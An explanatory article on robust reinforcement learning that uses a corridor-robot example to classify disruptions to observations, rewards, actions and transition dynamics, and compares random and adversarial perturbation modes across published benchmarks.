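# Disruptions in reinforcement learning: observations, rewards, actions and transition dynamics

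## The interaction loop and its notation

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The agent acts on an environment, the environment changes and returns a number that scores the result, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to collect a higher total over time. Engineers have used the method to play games, run energy systems, control robots and tune language models. A *disruption* is any way this interaction departs from what its designer intended, whether through chance, deliberate action or a fixed change in the world. Robust reinforcement learning is the search for agents that keep working when disruptions occur.

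The concern came from practice. Engineers usually train robot controllers in simulators, which differ from real hardware. For example, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that few simulators model the battery, so a controller may command a torque that a real motor cannot deliver when the battery's voltage drops. Real sensors and motors are also noisy and slow. In addition, an outsider can tamper with a neural network's inputs, a threat that Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) review in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*.

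### The undisturbed loop

A wheeled robot in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, has to reach a charging dock in cell 4.

Time runs in steps. The *state* $s$ is everything about the world that affects what happens next, which here is the cell the robot occupies. The *observation* is what the agent receives from its sensors; we assume for now that it matches the state exactly. The *action* $a$ is left, right or stop. The *transition function* $P(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability that the next state is $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. On a level floor, left or right moves the robot one cell with probability 0.9; otherwise the wheels slip and it stays put. The *reward* $r(s,a)$ is the score for one step. The robot gets −1 for every step until it docks, so shorter trips score higher.

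A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The robot's policy is simple: drive right in cells 1, 2 and 3, and left in cell 5. An *episode* is one run of the task, and this one ends when the robot docks or after 50 steps. The *return* is the sum of rewards over the episode, often with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

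Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the size of the effect of discounting. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the discount favours the shorter route. When a task has a known maximum length, the designer can set $\gamma = 1$, as the robot's designer does.

The *value function* $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows $\pi$. It satisfies a recursion, the *Bellman equation*, in which the value of a state equals the reward expected now plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands next:

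$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s') \Big]$$

For cell 3, the equation is $V(3) = -1 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times V(3)$, because the docked state has value 0 and a slip leaves the robot in cell 3. Solving it gives $V(3) \approx -1.11$. The same reasoning gives −2.22 for cell 2 and −3.33 for cell 1. The 50-step limit changes these values by far less than rounding does. Replacing the average over actions with a maximum gives the equation for the best achievable values instead of those of a particular policy.

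The states, actions, transition function, reward function and a horizon or discount factor make up a *Markov decision process* (MDP). "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state and action contain all the information that helps predict the next state and reward. Whether this assumption holds depends on how the designer sets up the problem, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists poor state design and an environment that changes over time among the reasons it can fail.

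The *nominal environment* is the one the designer had in mind, with transition function $P^0$ and reward function $r^0$. The environment the robot operates in may have a different $P$. If the real floor slopes down to the left, so that the wheels slip on 40% of attempts to drive right, the value of cell 1 falls from −3.33 to −5.00 even though the policy has not changed. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the *reality gap*, which is the difference between the two environments, from the *performance gap*, which is the absolute difference between a given policy's expected returns in them (1.67 in this case). A large reality gap need not produce a large performance gap, so one cannot infer a policy's robustness from the size of the change in the environment.

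### When the sensors do not give the state

Suppose the robot's only sensor is a rangefinder that measures the distance to the nearer end wall. The reading is then the same in cells 1 and 5, although the robot should drive right from one and left from the other.

A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, covers such cases. It extends the MDP with a set of possible observations and an observation function $O(x \mid s)$, the probability of observing $x$ when the state is $s$. If the sensors give the full state without noise, the POMDP reduces to an MDP.

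A policy that acts only on the latest observation is generally not the best one for a POMDP, because past observations and actions provide additional information about the state. Suppose the robot drives left and gets the same end-of-corridor reading. From cell 5 that command would have docked it nine times in ten, while from cell 1 it could only have pushed the robot against the wall. If both cells were equally likely beforehand, the probability of cell 1 is now 10/11. A probability distribution over states is called a *belief state*, and in principle the best policy acts on it. Finding that policy exactly is intractable for all but small problems, so, as Murphy describes, practitioners give the policy its last few observations or use a recurrent network, which keeps a memory from step to step. Much of the robustness literature still writes policies as functions of the latest observation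 alone, sometimes only to keep the notation short.

An agent with a faulty sensor is in a similar position to an agent in a POMDP, even when its nominal environment is an ordinary MDP. But training can account for a POMDP's observation function, because it is part of the nominal problem. A disruption departs from that problem, and the agent may never have encountered anything like it.

### One disrupted step, in order

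Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, a benchmark of more than sixty simulated tasks, put the main kinds of disruption into a single model that they call the Disrupted-MDP. It is an MDP with three added functions. $D_s$ changes the state on its way to the agent, $D_r$ changes the reward on its way to the agent, and $D_a$ changes the action on its way to the environment. In addition, the actual environment $(P, r)$ may differ from the nominal one $(P^0, r^0)$. A disruption can therefore enter at four *stages*: observation, reward, action and transition dynamics. (Gu and colleagues themselves count three "disruptors", because they put $D_s$ and $D_r$ under one heading, and some faults are hard to place under any scheme.)

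The table follows the robot through one step under a *compound disruption*, which affects all four stages at once. The robot is in cell 3, next to the dock. On the sloping floor, a stopped robot rolls one cell left with probability 0.2, but on the nominal floor it stays still.

| Order | Quantity | Notation | The robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True state | $s_t$ | Cell 3 |
| 2 | Observed state | $\tilde s_t = D_s(s_t)$ | Cell 5, because of glare on the position sensor |
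| 3 | Chosen action | $a_t \sim \pi_t(\cdot \mid \tilde s_t)$ | Left, which would be correct in cell 5 |
| 4 | Executed action | $\tilde a_t = D_a(a_t)$ | Stop, because the motor driver cuts the current |
| 5 | Next state | $s_{t+1} \sim P_t(\cdot \mid s_t, \tilde a_t)$ | Cell 2, because the robot rolls |
| 6 | True reward | $r(s_t, \tilde a_t)$ | −1 |
| 7 | Reported reward | $D_r(r)$ | 0, because the docking switch has jammed |

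Without the disruptions the robot would have read cell 3, driven right and docked with probability 0.9.

The transition function and the reward function depend on the true state and the executed action. The sensor reading affects the world only through the action the policy picks in response. The reward in row 7 reaches the agent with the next observation, at the start of step $t+1$, so Gu and colleagues write it as $r_{t+1}(s_t, \tilde a_t)$ when they describe the sequence of events, but as $r_k(s_k, \tilde a_k)$ when they write the objective. Both mean the reward for the action executed in that state. Formulas in different papers often differ by this shift of one in the index.

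A reward can also differ from its nominal form in two ways. If the robot's owner decides that docking no longer matters, the actual $r$ differs from $r^0$ and the task changes. If the docking switch jams, the task stays the same and only the reported reward is wrong.

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a later library from an overlapping team, covers the same parts of the MDP. It also adds delays in the control loop and changes in the appearance or meaning of the objects in a task.

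### What the objective counts

The aim in a Disrupted-MDP is to find the policy with the highest expected return in the actual environment:

$$\pi^\ast = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi, P}\big[\, r_1(s_1, \tilde a_1) + r_2(s_2, \tilde a_2) + \cdots + r_T(s_T, \tilde a_T) \,\big]$$

where $T$ is the last step of the episode. The sum counts true rewards, for executed actions, in true states. The agent has access to none of the three. It has $\tilde s$, its own choice $a$ and the reported reward. The step in the table adds −1 to the objective, although the agent received a report of 0.

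If $D_s$ and $D_a$ are plain functions that stay the same over time, one can put them straight into the Bellman equation (with $\gamma = 1$, as above):

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi\big(a \mid D_s(s)\big)\Big[ r\big(s, D_a(a)\big) + \sum_{s'} P\big(s' \mid s, D_a(a)\big)\, V^\pi(s') \Big]$$

$D_s$ appears inside the policy and $D_a$ inside the reward and transition functions, while $D_r$ does not appear. The policy is still written as $\pi$, but the actions that reach the environment come from $\pi$ with a faulty sensor at its input and a faulty motor at its output. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, also distinguish the policy that learning optimises from the implementation that produces the actions.

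The equation also shows how much harm a small fault can do. Suppose the sensor always reads cell 3 as cell 5 and everything else is nominal. The robot drives right from cell 2, reaches cell 3, reads "5", drives left, and repeats this until the episode ends. Its return from cells 1, 2 and 3 is −50. By comparison, the sloping floor changed the odds of every rightward move but added less than two steps from cell 1. If the sensor misreads cell 3 only once, that adds exactly two steps in expectation. The effect of this fault therefore depends heavily on how long it lasts.

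### Disruption in training and disruption of a frozen policy

Everything so far concerned an agent with a fixed policy. An agent that is still learning also turns its signals into changes in itself. One standard rule, temporal-difference learning, keeps an estimate $V$ of the value function and nudges it after each step:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,\big[\, r + \gamma V(s') - V(s) \,\big]$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the nudge. Under disruption the agent has to use the observed states and the reported reward. For the step in the table, the true record is "cell 3, stop, −1, cell 2". The agent's record, if it reads its next position correctly, is "cell 5, left, 0, cell 2". Suppose its estimates already equal the correct nominal values, and $\eta = 0.1$. The update then lowers the value of cell 5 from −1.11 to −1.22, although the robot was never there. Enough steps like this will spoil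 the estimates, and a policy built on them will carry the damage into an environment where every sensor works.

A *frozen policy* is one that no longer updates during testing. It maps observations to actions. Disrupting the observations, actions or transition dynamics can lower its return. Disrupting the reported reward cannot change its behaviour unless the policy takes past rewards as input, but it can still make the measured return wrong if the tester adds up reported rewards instead of true ones.

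Gu and colleagues run most of their experiments in one of two arrangements, which they call "in-training" and "post-training". In-training disruptions act during both training and testing, while post-training disruptions act only during testing, on a policy that learned without them. When the researchers added random noise to the observations or actions of a simulated runner called HalfCheetah, the returns of a standard learning algorithm fell quickly as the noise grew, especially in the post-training arrangement. A post-training score measures how a finished policy copes with a disruption it did not encounter in training. An in-training score combines two effects, because noise can corrupt what the agent learns but can also help it learn to cope.

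A third arrangement is to disrupt training and then test in the nominal environment, and it is the natural one for rewards. In one of the reward experiments in *Robust Gymnasium*, the agent trains on noisy rewards and is tested without disruption. The figure is still labeled "post-training", so it is safer to check what happened in each phase than to rely on the label.

Wibowo and colleagues also distinguish changes by when they occur. A change can come between training and deployment, during an interaction while the agent is still learning, or both. They measure the immediate loss separately from the later recovery. A frozen policy without memory can show only the loss, because nothing in it adapts to the change.

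## Deciding which part of the loop a disruption changes

If the corridor robot takes too long to dock, it may have a bad sensor, a weak motor or a sloping floor under it. All three lower the return, so the return alone does not identify which part of the loop changed. We can find that part by holding the true state fixed, following one step of the loop in order, and looking for the first quantity whose distribution differs from the nominal one. Later quantities may also differ, but only as a consequence of that first change.

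A tester would put the robot in cell 3 many times and check six things:

1. Does the position sensor read "3"? If not, the disruption is at the observation stage.
2. Given the reading "3", does the policy output "right"? If not, the fault is in the computer that runs the policy.
3. When the policy outputs "right", do the motors carry out "right"? If not, the disruption is at the action stage.
4. When the motors drive right, does the robot reach cell 4 nine times in ten? If not, the transition dynamics have changed.
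5. Is the true reward for the step still −1? If not, the task has changed.
6. Does the reward that reaches the agent match the true one? If not, the report is wrong.

The first "no" locates one disruption, but there may be others, so the tester should correct that quantity by hand and continue down the list. The order matters because the second check judges the robot's action against what it read. When glare made the robot read "5" in cell 3, it drove left, which is the correct response to "5", so the policy passes. The checks compare probabilities, not single events. The nominal floor causes a slip in one of every ten attempts on average, so forty slips in a hundred attempts at cell 3 are much stronger evidence of a disruption than a single slip.

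### Five factors of one step

Wibowo and colleagues provide a formal version of this. They write the joint probability of everything in one step as a product, with one factor for each quantity given those before it. They then make two assumptions: once the state and action are known, the observation has no further influence on the next state or on the reward. (Glare on a sensor does not itself move a robot.) This leaves five factors:

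$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\,p(o \mid s)\,p(a \mid s,o)\,p(s' \mid s,a)\,p(r \mid s,a,s')$$

A disruption can affect the state, the observation, the action, the next state or the reward. The state is a separate source of disruption only at the start of an episode, when it is drawn from the initial-state distribution $p(s_0)$, because every later state comes from the previous step's transition. If a slope keeps the robot in cell 1 for longer, the distribution of visited states changes, but it changes because the slope altered the transition dynamics $p(s' \mid s,a)$.

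In this scheme, a shift is a change in a rule that generates the data, rather than in the data themselves. A learning agent visits different states as its policy improves, and Wibowo and colleagues do not count that as a shift. They also do not count obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule, even though the scene is different at every step. If the obstacles start to move two cells at a time, the transition dynamics have changed.

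The table sorts ten faults. In the third column, $a$ stands for the action that the policy chose.

| Fault | First quantity to change | Factor | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position sensor reads one cell too high | Observation | $p(o \mid s)$ | Observation |
| Someone mounts the camera upside down | Observation | $p(o \mid s)$ | Observation |
| Engineers round the policy network's numbers to save memory | Chosen action | $p(a \mid s,o)$ | Action |
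| Weak motor delivers less torque than commanded | Executed action | $p(s' \mid s,a)$ | Action |
| Wind pushes the robot | Next state | $p(s' \mid s,a)$ | Transition dynamics |
| Robot starts in cell 1 instead of cell 3 | Initial state | $p(s_0)$ | Transition dynamics, by convention |
| Owner starts to charge for electricity | True reward | $p(r \mid s,a,s')$ | Reward (the task) |
| Human rater marks a failed docking as a success | Reported reward | $p(r \mid s,a,s')$ | Reward (the report) |
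| Dock moves to cell 2 | Depends on the definition of the state | Several | Several |
| Someone repaints the corridor, and the robot has a camera | Depends on the definition of the state | $p(o \mid s)$ or $p(s_0)$ | Observation, usually |

The rounding fault, which engineers call quantization, can change an action even when the observation is perfect. Suppose the network scores "right" at 1.24 and "stop" at 1.21. Both scores round to 1.2 at one decimal place, so the choice depends on how the program breaks ties. This is a change in what Wibowo and colleagues call *policy implementation*.

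None of the four stages is specifically for policy implementation or the initial state, but disruptions to either can be assigned to one of them. Rounding in the policy's implementation changes the action that reaches the environment for a given observation, so it belongs at the action stage. To classify changes to the initial state, one can add a dummy state before each episode, from which every action leads to the first real state. A new distribution of starting cells then changes the transition probabilities from the dummy state.

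The five factors contain only one reward, so a tester cannot use them to distinguish an owner who wants something new from a rater who makes mistakes. A tester who needs that distinction can add a sixth factor for the reported reward given the true reward.

The moved dock is harder to classify because the answer depends on what the state includes. If the state is only the robot's cell, moving the dock changes two rules: the episode now ends in cell 2, and the −1 penalty now continues in cell 4. If the state also includes the dock's position, both rules stay the same (for example, "the episode ends when the robot reaches the dock") and only the initial state differs. Wibowo and colleagues classify several published experiments with relocated targets or hazards in the second way. Both descriptions are correct, but they suggest different tests. The first treats the dock's position as fixed,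 while the second suggests training with the dock in many places.

### Why published taxonomies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the taxonomies' different purposes. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Moos, Hansel and colleagues, 2022) sorts training methods into four groups by what the adversary controls: transition, disturbance, action and observation. In a transition method, the adversary picks the transition function from an uncertainty set. In a disturbance method, it applies external forces, an idea from control engineering. Moos and colleagues say that these forces are another way to express uncertainty about the dynamics, so the two groups distinguish methods rather than faults. In the six checks, both show up as a different next state for the same state and executed action.

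Schott and colleagues focus on observations and transitions. They treat any interference with the action, the current state or the next state as a change to the transition function. They leave out the reward because an agent uses it only during training. Leaving it out is reasonable for most frozen policies, but not for an agent that keeps learning after deployment.

They also distinguish state changes by when they happen. If someone carries the robot from cell 3 to cell 5 after the policy has chosen "right" but before the motors respond, the robot drives into the end wall. If the person moves it after the motors have finished but before the next sensor reading, the robot reads "5" and drives left, as it should. The sensor was accurate both times, so neither case is an observation disruption, although in the first the agent acted on outdated information.

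Gu and colleagues group disruptions by the direction in which the signal travels, so they put the reported reward with the observed state. They group the true reward with the transition function because both belong to the environment. They divide changes to the environment into internal ones, such as lengthening a simulated robot's torso from 0.3 to 0.5, and external ones, such as wind or friction.

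In addition to the four stages, Chen and colleagues include two groups, delay and "semantic" shifts in the scene or the goal. The semantic group overlaps with the others. They say that changes in camera, lighting or colour act mainly through the observation, while moving a goal or object may also alter transitions and rewards.

Wibowo and colleagues classify the same visual changes differently. They put colours that stay fixed for an episode under the initial state, lights that move during an episode under transition dynamics, and only the camera under observation. The disagreement is about what the state contains. The colour of a wall is part of the state if the state describes the whole scene, but not if it contains only what affects later states and rewards. In the second case, repainting the wall changes the observation but not the state. A tester who reports robustness to visual changes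 should therefore specify which definition of the state they use.

| Taxonomy | Noise on motor commands | Wind | Changes to the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moos and colleagues | Action | Disturbance | Reviewed together with transitions |
| Schott and colleagues | Transition function | Transition function | Set aside |
| Gu and colleagues | Action | Environment | Reported: observation; true: environment |
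| Chen and colleagues | Action | Dynamics | Reward/cost |
| Wibowo and colleagues | Transition dynamics | Transition dynamics | Reward mechanism |

Even a well-known method can be classified in three different ways. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, a second agent learns to disturb the first while it trains. Moos and colleagues list this as a disturbance method, and Chen and colleagues list it as a dynamics method. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (Zhang, Wang and Boedecker, 2022) describes it as perturbing the agent's actions. Each classification makes some sense, because a force on a joint that a motor already drives has much the same effect as a different motor command, whereas a sideways push on the body may match no command.

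### Noise on actions as a change in dynamics

This overlap can be made exact. Let $D(a' \mid a)$ be the probability that the environment receives action $a'$ when the policy chose $a$, and suppose it is the same in every state. The probability of reaching $s'$ after choosing $a$ is then an average over the actions that might actually occur:

$$P_D(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{a'} D(a' \mid a)\, P(s' \mid s,a')$$

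The expected reward needs the same treatment:

$$r_D(s,a) = \sum_{a'} D(a' \mid a)\, r(s,a')$$

Putting both into the Bellman equation gives

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[ r_D(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_D(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s') \Big]$$

This is the equation for an ordinary MDP with transition function $P_D$, reward function $r_D$ and no action noise. It holds for every policy, so the same policy is best in both descriptions.

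On the sloping floor from the previous section, for example, an attempt to drive right succeeds with probability 0.6. The probability is the same on the level floor if the motor driver executes "stop" in place of one "right" command in three, because $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.9 = 0.6$. The value of cell 1 is −5.00 in both cases, and a record of positions and chosen actions can't show whether the floor or the motor driver is at fault when the robot drives right. The tester has to measure the current that reaches the motors, which is the third check on the list.

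The rewards matter as soon as they depend on the action. Suppose a step costs 2 if the motors run and 1 if they do not. On the slope the motors run on every attempt, so it costs 3.33 on average to get from cell 3 to the dock. With the faulty driver they run on only two attempts in three, and the average cost is 2.78. Someone who rewrote the transitions but left the rewards alone would get 3.33 for both. (If the reward also depends on the next state, the average has to weight each executed action by how likely it is given where the robot ended up.)

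Some dynamics changes cannot be written as action disruptions, because each distribution in $P_D$ is a mixture of distributions that the robot's existing actions already produce in that state. On the level floor, no mixture of left, right and stop moves the robot from cell 3 to cell 4 with probability above 0.9, or moves it two cells at once, but a tailwind might do either. An action disruption also cannot reproduce the effect of a patch of oil in cell 2 alone, unless $D$ can vary with the state. Action disruption is therefore a restricted kind of dynamics change, as Schott and colleagues also note, and a policy that tolerates noisy motors may still fail in wind.

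The classification also depends on what $a$ stands for. Wibowo and colleagues define $p(a \mid s,o)$ as the distribution of the *executed* action, which would put motor noise under policy implementation. But when they classify the action noise in *Robust Gymnasium*, they use $a$ for the action before the noise, which puts the noise under transition dynamics. Either definition works if the analyst uses it consistently.

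### Why observation errors do not reduce in the same way

Suppose the sensor always reads cell 3 as cell 5. Two policies both drive right on reading "3", but on reading "5" the first drives left and the second drives right. In cell 3, the first policy now drives left, away from the dock, and the second drives right and docks with probability 0.9.

No single changed transition function, combined with a perfect sensor, can reproduce the sensor fault for both policies. With a perfect sensor, both policies read "3" in cell 3 and choose "right", so the transition function cannot send one left and the other right. Action noise, by contrast, could be reduced to a single changed transition function that worked for both policies.

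An observation error limits the information a policy can act on. For example, the rangefinder gives the same reading in cells 1 and 5. If the robot starts in either cell with equal probability and has a perfect sensor, it drives right from cell 1 and left from cell 5, and its average return is −2.22. A policy that acts only on the latest range reading must treat the two cells alike. Its best option there is to choose left or right with equal probability, which gives about −3.33, though a policy with memory can do better.

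Some observation errors lose no information. A sensor that swaps the labels of cells 1 and 5 will ruin a frozen policy, but an agent that trains with the swapped labels can do as well as before.

For one frozen policy, an observation fault and a motor fault can be equivalent in a weaker sense. A robot that misreads cell 3 and drives left behaves exactly like a robot that reads cell 3 correctly but has motors that reverse there. The policy gets the same return under either fault. But the equivalent motor fault depends on the policy, so this equivalence doesn't help in deciding which policy to deploy or how to train one.

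### Reward uncertainty as transition uncertainty

Uncertainty about the true reward, by contrast, can move into the transition function. The trick is to make the latest reward part of the state. Let $R(y' \mid s,a,s')$ be the uncertain probability of receiving reward $y'$. The augmented state is the pair $(s,y)$, where $y$ is the reward for the step just completed, and its transition function is

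$$\bar P(s', y' \mid s, y, a) = P(s' \mid s,a)\, R(y' \mid s,a,s')$$

The reward in the new problem is $y'$, which the agent collects on arrival, so the reward function is fixed and known. The return is unchanged, and $\bar P$ contains all the uncertainty about $R$.

For instance, if the price of electricity varies, a step might cost 2 with unknown probability $q$ and 1 otherwise. When the robot drives right from cell 3, it lands in "cell 4, cost 2" with probability $0.9q$ and in "cell 4, cost 1" with probability $0.9(1-q)$. It slips and lands in "cell 3, cost 2" with probability $0.1q$ and in "cell 3, cost 1" with probability $0.1(1-q)$. The unknown price is now an unknown transition probability, so methods for uncertain transitions apply. It is therefore natural to treat the two together, and Moos and colleagues review transition and reward methods in one section.

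The argument requires the uncertainty set for $\bar P$ to keep the movement probabilities fixed. Otherwise the worst case will include slippery floors that nobody suspected, and the resulting policy will be too cautious. The argument also applies only to rewards that count towards the objective. Adding a jammed docking switch's false reports to the return would change the task, but they can still be included in the state as something the agent observes.

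### Changes that observations do not reveal

The six checks assume that the tester knows the true state. A deployed agent usually has only its observations, where two changes can offset each other. Wibowo and colleagues give an example with two states, left and right. At first the camera is accurate, and the agent has a 0.7 chance of starting on the left. Then the chance of a left start falls to 0.3 and, at the same time, the camera begins to mirror its image, so the chance that the first image shows left is still 0.7.

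| True side | Camera shows | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.7 | 0 |
| Left | Right | 0 | 0.3 |
| Right | Left | 0 | 0.7 |
| Right | Right | 0.3 | 0 |

The camera shows "left" with probability 0.7 before and after. A monitor that compares the images at the start of each episode with those from training would therefore raise no alarm, even though every image is now wrong. But the joint distribution of states and observations has changed in all four rows. Wibowo and colleagues argue that changes to different factors can never cancel in the full joint distribution, because each factor generates a different part of it. The only exception they allow is a change in situations that never occur, such as a sensor fault in a cell the robot never visits.

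Acting can expose the problem. Suppose a "right" command moves the agent to the right-hand side, or leaves it there if it is already there. The agent sees "left", chooses "right" and expects the image to change. With the disruption, however, the agent is already on the right when it sees "left", so it stays there and the image still shows "left".

Even this does not show which part has failed. Reversed motors, with a normal camera and the original 0.7 start, would produce the same sequence of images and commands. Unless the rewards differ between the two sides, the tester cannot tell the two explanations apart from the agent's record and needs an independent measurement, such as a person who looks at where the robot is. Wibowo and colleagues do not answer the general question of when the source of a change can be identified from such data. For now, a claim about which part failed is safest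 when the experimenter introduced the fault deliberately or measured the true state directly.

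## Choosing the mode, strength and timing of a disruption

A tester who has decided to disrupt the corridor robot's position sensor still has to choose the mode, strength and timing of the disruption. The mode is how the error is chosen: it could be random, whatever amount does the most harm, or exactly one cell. The strength is the size of the error, which could be a millimetre or a metre. The timing covers how long the error lasts, which could be one step or the whole episode. The tester can change each of these independently.

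Published lists of modes often include other properties of a disruption. Gu and colleagues list four modes: random disturbance, adversarial disturbance, internal dynamic shift and external disturbance. But the last two refer to the part of the environment that changes, and a change to either part could be random, adversarial or fixed. Chen and colleagues include "non-stationary" among their modes, which describes timing. Here, mode refers only to the procedure that generates the disruption.

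### Random, adversarial and specified disruptions

Suppose an observation $s_t$ is a list of $d$ sensor readings. In random mode, the tester adds noise from a chosen distribution, such as a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\tilde s_t = s_t + \xi_t, \qquad \xi_t \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

In adversarial mode, a function $h$ replaces each observation with the one that lowers the expected return most, within a limit $\epsilon$:

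$$\tilde s_t = h(s_t), \qquad h = \arg\min_{h'} \; \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to } \lVert h'(s) - s \rVert \le \epsilon \text{ for every } s$$

In specified mode, the tester picks the change in advance:

$$\tilde s_t = s_t + c$$

The same modes exist at the other stages. For example, a tester can draw gravity at random from a range, let an adversary pick it from that range, or set it to 1.2 times its normal value.

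The mode of disruption determines what a test measures. Testing with random noise measures the average loss if real errors follow the chosen distribution. Testing with a specified change measures the response to a known fault, such as a motor that delivers 80% of its torque, but the result may not hold at 70%. An adversary searches for the worst loss within the limit on the disruption but may not find it, so the return under an adversary is only an upper bound on the worst-case return.

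Random and adversarial disruptions with the same size limit can differ greatly in the harm they do. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) tested a trained policy for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, by changing each reading it received by at most 0.15. The average return was 5,861 without disruption, 5,528 with random noise and −841 with the strongest adversary. Five other adversaries produced returns between −493 and 5,071. Someone who had tried only the weakest of them would have concluded that the policy loses about 13% of its return in the worst case. On HalfCheetah, that same adversary did less harm than random noise, with a return of 5,584 compared with 5,336 under noise.

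A claim about an adversary needs to include what information the adversary had. Many methods assume that it has the policy network's weights and can calculate which small change to the input would alter the output most. In Schott and colleagues' general model, the adversary has access to the true state, the observation and the chosen action. Qiaoben and colleagues' strongest adversary also needs training in the environment. It first trains a second policy to get the lowest return it can, then picks observation errors that make the original policy imitate the second one. The observation adversary in Chen and colleagues' library works only on policy networks without memory.

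### Why random noise rarely hits the harmful direction

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions by summing 27 readings, each weighted +1 or −1, and changes its choice when the sum moves far enough. Each reading may be wrong by up to $\epsilon$. If an adversary sets each error to $\epsilon$ times the reading's weight, the sum moves by $27\epsilon$.

Random errors mostly cancel. An error that is uniform between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ has variance $\epsilon^2/3$, so the sum of 27 independent errors has standard deviation

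$$\sqrt{27 \times \epsilon^2/3} = 3\epsilon$$

The adversary's change is nine standard deviations away, which random noise will practically never reach. For $d$ readings, the distance is $\sqrt{3d}$ standard deviations, which is over 130 for an Atari game with more than 6,000 pixel values.

The same thing happens if we measure the length of the whole perturbation instead. A random vector of length 1 in $d$ dimensions typically has a component of only about $1/\sqrt d$ along any given direction. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives the example of a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs, where random noise has to be at least 15 times as large as the smallest harmful perturbation to reach an error rate of 1%.

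Running more random trials may not reveal errors that an adversary could cause. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) proves that the chance of a random perturbation causing an error can shrink exponentially with the dimension, even for inputs that an adversary can easily exploit. High dimension alone does not make random noise harmless, though. In another case the paper describes, typical inputs get closer to the decision boundary as the dimension grows, and random noise keeps a constant chance of causing an error. In the Atari experiments of Qiaoben and colleagues, random noise cut one agent's Space Invaders score from 509 to 217. A policy's small errors can also build up over an episode, which doesn't happen when a classifier makes a single decision.

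The cancellation depends on the errors being independent, which is worth checking in the code. The Ant example in *Disruptor Modules*, the documentation for Gu and colleagues' Robust-Gymnasium benchmark, draws a single random number and adds it to all the readings. In the example above, if 14 weights are +1 and 13 are −1, a shared error of $\xi$ moves the sum by only $\xi$. If all the weights are +1, it moves the sum by $27\xi$. Shared noise tests only one direction out of 27, so the result depends on how the policy responds in that direction.

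### Units of strength

The simplest way to set the strength of noise is to use the same absolute value for every reading, such as a standard deviation of 0.1, but a robot's readings usually have different units. An error of 0.1 radians in a joint's angle is almost six degrees, while an error of 0.1 radians per second in its speed may be negligible if the joint turns quickly.

Relative noise scales with each sensor's ordinary spread $\hat\sigma_i$:

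$$\sigma_i = c\,\hat\sigma_i$$

If one reading has a spread of 0.2 and another a spread of 5, absolute noise of 0.1 is half the first spread and 2% of the second. With $c = 0.1$, both get noise equal to a tenth of their spread. But a reading that hardly varies gets hardly any noise, even if small errors in it matter a lot, as could be true of the height of a balancing robot's body. The spreads also depend on which policy collected the reference data.

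The same number can describe different amounts of noise. Chen and colleagues test Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 and uniform noise on [−0.10, 0.10], which has a standard deviation of 0.058. In their reward experiments, they match the standard deviations by using Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and uniform noise on [−0.866, 0.866]. Gu and colleagues call the second parameter of their Gaussian a variance when they define it and a standard deviation when they report experiments. A variance of 0.1 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.32, which is more than three times as large as a standard deviation of 0.1.

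An adversary's perturbation $\delta$ needs a hard limit, usually on its norm. The maximum norm limits each reading separately, so $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$ means that no reading moves by more than $\epsilon$. The Euclidean norm limits the length of the whole perturbation. If an observation has 27 readings and each moves by $\epsilon$, the perturbation has maximum norm $\epsilon$ but length $\sqrt{27}\,\epsilon \approx 5.2\epsilon$. Qiaoben and colleagues use the maximum norm for robots and the Euclidean norm for Atari games, so their limits of 0.15 for Ant and 0.014 for BeamRider are not comparable. A limit can also be too loose to be useful. Schott and colleagues note that if the uncertainty set is extremely large, training for the worst case eventually leads to a policy that picks every action with equal probability.

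A multiplier is often the natural way to express the strength of a disruption to a physical parameter. Chen and colleagues multiply gravity for three walking and running robots by 0.9 or 1.1 at their mildest level and by 0.6 or 1.4 at their harshest. Because the counterpart of halving a mass is doubling it, not multiplying it by 1.5, the library can sample multipliers on a logarithmic scale. A multiplier has no effect on a parameter that is normally zero, such as wind, so a disruption to such a parameter needs a value in physical units.

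The levels are also specific to each task. On a robot-arm task, motor strength is multiplied by 0.1 at level 3 and by 2 at level 4, while on the walking robots it is multiplied by 0.6 or 1.4 at level 4. Two policies that survive level 4 on different tasks have therefore not necessarily survived equally strong disruptions. Equalizing strength between stages is even harder and is part of scoring a test.

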